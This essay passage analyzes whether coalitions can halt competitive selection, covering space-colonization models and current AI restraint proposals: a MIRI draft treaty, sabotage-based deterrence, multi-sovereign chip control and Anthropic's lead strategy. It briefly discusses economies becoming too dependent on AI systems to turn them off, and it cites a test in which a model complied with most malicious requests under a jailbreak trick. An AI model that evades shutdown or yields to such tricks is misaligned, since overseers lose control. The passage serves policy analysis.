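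Colonists who spend time on things other than expansion can fall behind those who don't. Suppose most colonies grow for 50 years, then send ships 10 light-years at half light speed. Each step takes 70 years, so their frontier advances at about 14% of light speed. Another group spends ten extra years at each star on music, so its frontier advances at 12.5%. After 10,000 years, the first group is about 1,430 light-years out and the second is 1,250. The musicians keep the stars they have settled, but every star ahead of them is already taken. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson says that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

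Selection also favors tougher ships. If the danger per light-year is constant and a colony must launch a trillion ships for one to get through, ships that can penetrate twice as far need only a million launches. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher ship.

An early start does not protect slow colonists for long, and the eventual winners may not leave early. Hanson finds two cases in which colonists do best by staying at home until growth there begins to slow. Economic growth on Earth has tended to speed up over history, so colonists with the winning preferences might wait, which could give a coalition some time. But an outsider trying to escape suppression will probably leave as soon as it can, even if waiting would have let it travel faster.

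Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, and it is unclear whether slower ways of life could survive there. On a mailing list in March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

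Hanson (2003) later wrote that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". This extends Bostrom's argument for a singleton from one planet to all of space, which makes universal coverage a very demanding requirement.

The argument depends on many rounds of selection, but there may be few. *Space races* observes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so competition acts over many generations, whereas long-range settlement would involve only a few. *Relativistic Colonization* summarizes a long-range model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who argue that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and settle the stars there. If they are right, whoever launches first could decide what most of the universe is like before selection has much effect.

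Hanson (2008) says that the character of the colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A coalition would find coordination easiest while everyone still lives in one solar system.

### Waiting until colonists are loyal

A coalition that sends out colonists risks creating the outsiders it fears, because the colonists would be too far away to supervise and their goals might change over millions of years. Bostrom regards this as a technical problem. He suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require them to pass the same desire on to any descendants they create. As technology improves, the colonists would have to check their descendants more and more thoroughly, so that the chance of a defection approaches zero. The singleton could postpone expansion until it can do all this.

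It is not quite enough for the chance to approach zero, because the number of colonies keeps growing. Suppose the first generation has 1,000 colonies, the number doubles each generation, and each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting. After 20 generations there have been about a billion colonies and some 1,000 defections. If the chance halves every generation, each one adds an expected 0.001 defections, which is small but never stops adding up. If it falls to a quarter every generation, the expected total never exceeds 0.002. The checks have to improve faster than the colonies multiply. (Real colonies could not keep doubling forever, since the speed of light limits how many new stars they reach.)

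In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik writes that preserving goals looks very difficult in any complex system, especially a chaotic one, and he is unsure whether even a superintelligent civilization would manage it. Finnveden and his co-authors are more optimistic and think stable values could survive any distance with enough error correction. If two branches had developed different methods by the time they met, they could resolve the difference with a procedure that both had kept unchanged since they separated.

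This procedure would resolve honest differences, but a colony whose values had changed might refuse to follow it. Loyal neighbors could then contain the defector without help from home, if they noticed the change early and attacking was not too difficult. A disloyal colony among a thousand loyal ones is in a much worse position than a runaway surrounded by empty stars.

The coalition does not need to leave Earth soon to survive. Complex life here probably has one or two billion years left, so even ten thousand years of preparation would use a negligible part of that time. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that a civilization that only wanted to outlive the planet could settle a few neighboring solar systems, which messages could reach in only a few years.

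But the coalition can postpone colonization only if everyone else waits too. While it studies how to make colonists loyal, it has to stop every group that would rather leave at once. Like a ban on superior AI, the postponement requires universal coverage of one activity, in this case leaving for space, for as long as it lasts.

### Claiming everything first

Finnveden and his co-authors note that unauthorized travel would probably stop being a danger once the institution had sent out its own colonists and controlled every resource within reach. A runaway ship would then have no unclaimed resources to grow with. If one solar system can supply probes for every reachable galaxy, the coalition could launch them all from home and inspect each one before it left.

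That would not remove the problem of loyalty, because each probe would have to copy itself billions of times to settle a large galaxy. The coalition also could not correct a mistake after launch, since the fastest probes would be practically impossible to catch. So it must either leave before it trusts its colonists or guard the exits for longer.

The coalition might prefer a middle course, which is to try to settle the surrounding stars before a runaway's descendants do, even if it can't catch the runaway itself. With 95% of the available industry, it could send about nineteen ships for every one of theirs. The runaways would keep their first star but might get few others. Their head start would matter much less if they had to spread in every direction while the coalition's ships were already arriving from several sides.

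### Expanding now and living well later

A group with uncompetitive tastes may not need a coalition's protection. It could apply to space the strategy that Assadi describes, competing as hard as anyone until the race is over. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) examines two versions of this idea, a general one from Paul Christiano and one about space from Carl Shulman.

Christiano argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will compete just as hard as a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself, or work with others to stop him. Evolution has often favored selfish creatures because most animals pursue immediate goals instead of planning for distant ones. Among agents who do plan, Christiano expects selection to favor patience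 over selfishness.

This could work well in space, because instructions for what to do later take up little room. If they slowed a ship by one part in a billion, it would arrive about a year late after traveling a billion light-years. Luck with dust and engine failures would probably matter more than that delay. The musicians in the earlier example lost the frontier because they stopped for ten years at every star, but they could have kept up by postponing the concerts until there were no more stars to claim.

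It would work less well against rivals who want only to spread. Such rivals would burn a whole solar system to go slightly faster, and the patient group would have to do the same or fall behind. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy and shortens a journey of a billion light-years by roughly nine million years. That is less than 1% of the trip but plenty of time to take over a galaxy. The patient group might therefore win its share of the universe but use up much of that share on the way. It could stop burning resources once no unclaimed places lay ahead, so the last places it reached should survive mostly intact.

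Tomasik accepts that patient altruists might remain competitive, so that altruism need not disappear. He has several doubts about the more hopeful conclusion that they will prevail:

- Selfish people can be strategic too. Corporations and the wealthy already have great influence, and he does not see how caring about events a million years from now would help anyone displace them. They will also invest in AGI and try to shape its values.
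- Selfish people may become just as patient. Someone who expects to live for billions of years has a personal reason to care about the distant future.
- Much of today's kindness comes from emotions that do not serve any long-term plan, and competition may weed those out.
- Values change even when selection is weak, so he expects future agents to value quite different things from people today.

He expects altruists to remain a minority, perhaps in roughly the same proportion as among powerful people today. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of Christiano's argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about the outcome. It also recasts Christiano's "altruists" as "longtermists", because his first premise would otherwise be much less plausible. That supports Tomasik's point that a selfish person can be patient as easily as a kind one.

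Even if patience does pay, it protects only goals that can wait, and a race between galaxies could last a billion years.

### Civilizations from elsewhere

A coalition that covered everyone from Earth could still meet an alien civilization. It can't sign an agreement with a civilization that it doesn't know exists, and it can't keep that civilization small. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* mentions Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI singleton on Earth might face competition from extraterrestrials. Selection would then return between civilizations, as Bostrom says it does between countries.

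Aliens will probably not be a problem until the very distant future. Finnveden and his co-authors cite a model by Tristan Cook (2022) in which we will probably not see another civilization for billions of years, even assuming that aliens are fairly common. They therefore doubt that aliens would upset a stable institution within the next few million years.

The possibility of aliens is also a weak reason to hurry. Suppose two civilizations a billion light-years apart spread toward each other at nearly the speed of light. If they start at the same time, each gets about 500 million light-years. If one waits a million years, the border moves half a million light-years toward it, so it loses about 0.1% of its share. If it instead starts on time but travels 1% slower, it loses about 0.5%. These figures ignore the expansion of space, which slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach. A coalition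 could therefore spend a long time making its colonists loyal and lose very little territory to aliens, as long as each side could hold what it had.

Whether it could is much harder to say. Finnveden and his co-authors note that aliens could be at least as strong as we are when we first meet them. If nobody can threaten territory that others occupy, each civilization can keep its own institutions indefinitely. If invasion or destruction is possible, they think the outcome is hard to predict.

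Distance could help either side. An attacker 1,000 light-years away sees its target as it was 1,000 years ago, and the target has at least another 1,000 years to grow before the fleet arrives. But light from the launch barely outruns a fast fleet. A defender would have 1,000 years' warning of a fleet traveling at half light speed, but only about ten years' warning at 99% of light speed. Very fast weapons would therefore favor surprise attacks, and a coalition that feared them would always have to keep its defenses ready.

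The expansion of space will eventually separate groups of galaxies from one another. Finnveden et al. cite Toby Ord's (2021) prediction that in about 150 billion years, only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies will be reachable. If a single institution controls such a group by then, no outsider will ever be able to reach it again.

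## Who must take part in current proposals to restrain AI

Proposals to restrain AI cover the coming years or decades, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. People who want restraint still disagree about who has to take part. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which those two countries would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance.

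Multi-sovereign deterrence, proposed in 2026, would add an international body that controls most of the world's advanced AI chips and would let many countries switch those chips off. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) instead urges the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this policy.

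### Delaying one technology or halting selection

A coalition needs much less to delay one technology than to halt competitive selection. If an outsider grows one percentage point a year faster than the coalition, it gains only about 22% on the coalition in 20 years. A coalition that only wants to keep everyone from building superintelligence during those years can ignore this faster growth, but one that wants to halt selection must eventually limit it and keep limiting it permanently.

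Scher and colleagues want their ban to last until, among other things, researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think this may take decades. Meanwhile, companies could keep using today's AI and build specialized systems such as self-driving cars. A firm that replaced its staff with permitted AI could therefore still outgrow one that didn't.

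Hendrycks and colleagues don't want their standoff to last for decades. They hope it ends with a slow project to build superintelligence, supervised by several countries. Until then, they advise states to compete in chip manufacturing, drones and the use of AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they warn that this competition could push managers into handing decisions to AI, until the economy depends too heavily on AI systems for anyone to risk turning them off. They propose keeping AI systems under human authority, giving them a duty of loyalty and improving forecasts. These remedies might make delegation safer, but a firm that delegates more would still have an advantage.

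Anthropic wants democracies to adopt AI faster and to set the rules for its use while they are ahead, and it doesn't propose any halt.

Multi-sovereign deterrence comes closest to halting selection. The argument for it is that even if states had equal AI capabilities, one could still pull ahead by automating its factories, army and ministries faster than its rivals. The international body would therefore monitor how countries use AI as well as how they train it, and would share the resulting inventions among its members. Countries would then lose less by keeping people in charge. But supervising the use of AI across whole economies is a far larger job than watching for big training runs.

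### Who has to be inside

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries" to be effective. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

However, only those two countries have to agree at the start. Under the proposal, they would bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions, and would suppress dangerous development wherever that fails. The United States and China would control the rules, which would cover everyone, through an Executive Council that could admit more members. Other parties to the treaty could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

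A company or a research group could also break the ban, so the coalition has to enforce it within countries. The draft forbids training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Anyone could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and, at full speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations.

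Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. After a little over four years at that rate, a developer would need only 10^22 operations to do what takes 10^24 today, and 16 H100s could perform them in about a week. They would therefore also ban research that advances general AI.

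The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them individually. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of machine intelligence without attracting attention. If some research continues despite the ban, the coalition will have to watch more and more people over time.

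Deterrence by sabotage requires no signed agreement, but each state that could build superintelligence must know that its rivals can disable its project and are ready to do so. Threats only work on actors who weigh the consequences, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. Strong states would deter one another and together dominate the weak actors.

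Anthropic's proposed coalition can exclude China, but it needs allies. The most advanced chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and any of these countries could weaken the policy by selling China what the others withhold. Multi-sovereign deterrence could begin with a few willing European countries, but it would eventually need the United States and China because its international body couldn't control most of the world's chips without them.

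### What happens to outsiders

Under the draft treaty, countries that stay out lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tries to build superintelligence, any member may respond with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or air strikes, normally only after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. Members may not use force to take territory or change a government, and they must stop once the danger is over. A country that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Members may still attack it if they find credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

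Scher and colleagues thus propose universal coverage by jurisdiction, backed by dominance. They don't say how large a margin of power this takes. The United States and China together would have an enormous margin over a small country without nuclear weapons, but they might not dare to strike a nuclear-armed outsider that can retaliate, although their limited aims would give it less reason to fear conquest.

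The coalition has no such margin if the violator is one of its two leaders. Surprise inspections require the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own intelligence operations and act on credible evidence without waiting for the Council. Enforcement between the two therefore ultimately depends on the same threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

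They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state worried about a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten things unrelated to AI.

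As with other forms of denial, a weaker state might be able to sabotage a stronger state's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. But deterrence could fail if AI developers learned to spread their work across many small sites, because attackers would have far more targets to find.

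Multi-sovereign deterrence gives more countries a way to stop dangerous projects. About 30% of the members could switch off a project's chips, so in a group of 20 countries with one vote each, any six could do it. Countries with the means could also attack a facility on their own if the wrong people gained control of the international body. To get holdouts to join, the members would announce in advance what they regard as a threat, then move from trade restrictions to sabotage and, in extreme cases, missile strikes. A nuclear-armed holdout might take this as preparation for war, even if the members insisted they only wanted cooperation.

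Anthropic's policy toward China relies on tighter controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment, without the use of force. Anthropic also wants to end two ways around the controls. The first is smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. American law restricts the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May. The second is distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

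### What a lead of months is worth

The United States and its allies are already far ahead of China in AI computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much of it as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Yet Anthropic puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, and calls such estimates uncertain.

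Anthropic attributes the small lag to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, along with the talent of Chinese researchers. If it is right, closing the first three routes could lengthen the lead considerably. But the small lag could also mean that ideas spread too easily for chip controls to create a two-year lead. Nobody has tried controls without the loopholes, so it isn't clear which explanation is better.

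A coalition that slows down uses up its lead. If outsiders are L months behind and keep working at the coalition's old pace, while the coalition continues at a fraction f of that pace, they catch up after

L/(1 − f) months.

| Outsiders' lag | Coalition stops | Coalition works at half speed | Coalition works at nine-tenths speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 12 months | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
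| 24 months | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

Even the lead that Anthropic hopes for would therefore allow only a short pause. The lead could last for decades only if the coalition barely slowed down. To stop for as long as Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, a coalition has to stop outsiders too.

Once the leader pauses, however, outsiders can copy only until they catch up, and then they have to make progress themselves. If Chinese companies depend on American models as heavily as Anthropic claims, they would slow down at that point, and an American pause could delay superintelligence by more than six months. Scher and his co-authors likewise say it is unclear how long anyone would need to get from today's best models to superintelligence.

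AI that does its own research would make every month of a lead more important. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The leader could pause just before this point and give its rivals a chance to get there first, or continue and have very little time to notice mistakes.

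The concentration of chips makes large projects fairly easy to find. A data center with more than 10,000 H100s usually occupies a large site with its own electrical substation, and satellites can detect the heat. But the coalition may have little time to act after finding one. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and a country has 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Council calls for them. Existing models have already crossed that limit without becoming superintelligent, so a cheater would need to go much further. That gives the coalition more time, but nobody knows how much.

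Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty shortens the warning time by letting countries keep their chips. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the additional risk so that people can keep using existing AI.

A coalition also has to stop its members from giving the technology away. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable chips can run it and remove its safeguards. Anthropic says Chinese companies often publish their weights but seem to be moving away from this for their best models. If a coalition wants to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, the date when someone first publishes the weights of a model with those abilities matters more than the gap between the leading companies.

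### Whether seeking dominance invites attack

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue against a proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on power. Satellites could easily spot its main facility, and China would have reason to attack it, because the United States could use an AI it controlled to dominate China, and an AI it lost control of could endanger everyone. The project would therefore provoke an attack, even though dominance was supposed to keep the United States safe from one.

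Anthropic worries more about a close race, in which it thinks companies will release models too quickly and governments will hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, it cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It expects a large lead to deter aggression and give the United States leverage over Beijing.

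A lead of 12 to 24 months is less threatening than a declared attempt to rule the world, but Anthropic also expects the lead to strengthen the American military and to compound as AI helps build better AI. Chinese leaders who believed this would have a reason to act before 2028. Hendrycks and colleagues say superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. Anthropic doesn't consider how China might sabotage American data centers in response.

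Anthropic reports that China has so far responded to the chip controls with smuggling and copying, and it describes no attacks on AI data centers. This is some evidence that a modest lead doesn't provoke the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. But it is little evidence of how China would respond to a lead that its leaders believed would soon become permanent. Before attacking, those leaders would have to consider that the United States could retaliate against China's data centers, and that a successful attack might delay the American project by only a few months.

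The threat of sabotage has a similar weakness, because a lead can grow a little every month without ever giving the other side an obvious moment to strike. Secret sabotage may also go unnoticed, since training runs often go wrong by themselves, and a victim that doesn't know it was sabotaged won't learn to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance what they would attack and how, but leave the exact limits to governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes sections on how likely such a standoff is and how to make it more stable.

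Scher et al. argue that winning the race would not make anyone safe, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. A lead could still help if the leader used it to slow down and do more safety work. Anthropic says a lead would ease the pressure to rush, but it does not specify when the leader would slow down. Without a commitment to slow down at a set point, American companies could keep racing each other after pulling ahead of Chinese ones.

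### Who could block an agreement

Treaties also have critics. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They expect that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that states would break their promises without verification or the threat of force. Scher and colleagues try to meet these objections with proposals to track chips, interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and authorize attacks on violators.

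Inspections and intelligence could still miss a determined cheater. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a vast bioweapons program, and Western governments learned its scale only after people who had worked in it defected. An AI project of that size would be easier to find because it would need a lot of electricity as well as people, but a small project based on better algorithms might not need much of either.

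None of these proposals requires every country to agree, so no small state could prevent a coalition from forming. But the draft treaty can't take effect without both the United States and China, so either could block it at the outset. Its drafters acknowledge that neither is now worried enough to sign.

Once the ban was in force, either country could block attempts to loosen or tighten it, so a deadlock would leave it unchanged. The treaty's director-general could lower the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, fixed limits would permit more capable AI every year. A country that wanted to escape the ban could therefore get much of what it wanted by refusing to update it, without having to repeal it.

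Multi-sovereign deterrence reduces this danger by letting a minority of countries stop a project, but a group of countries can then more easily shut down harmless work, perhaps to win concessions on another issue. The threshold has to be low enough that a violator's allies can't protect it and high enough that a few countries can't extort the rest. The suggested 30% is only an illustration.

Supporters of a treaty and supporters of a US lead also disagree about when to negotiate. Anthropic favors talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thinks they will be most productive when the United States is far ahead. Scher and his co-authors would have the two countries start from their current positions. In one possible sequence they describe, the two governments first issue a joint declaration, set up secure lines of communication and tell each other about their most important AI systems and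 largest training runs. They negotiate limits and bring in the rest of the world only after that. In 2024, the two countries made a narrower agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons.

Waiting might get the United States better terms, but China has more reason to accept limits while it can still expect something in return. If China comes to believe that the American lead will be permanent, it may turn to secret facilities or sabotage instead. Delay would also leave more chips to track and more efficient algorithms in circulation, so an agreement could be harder to enforce even if the United States had a stronger bargaining position.
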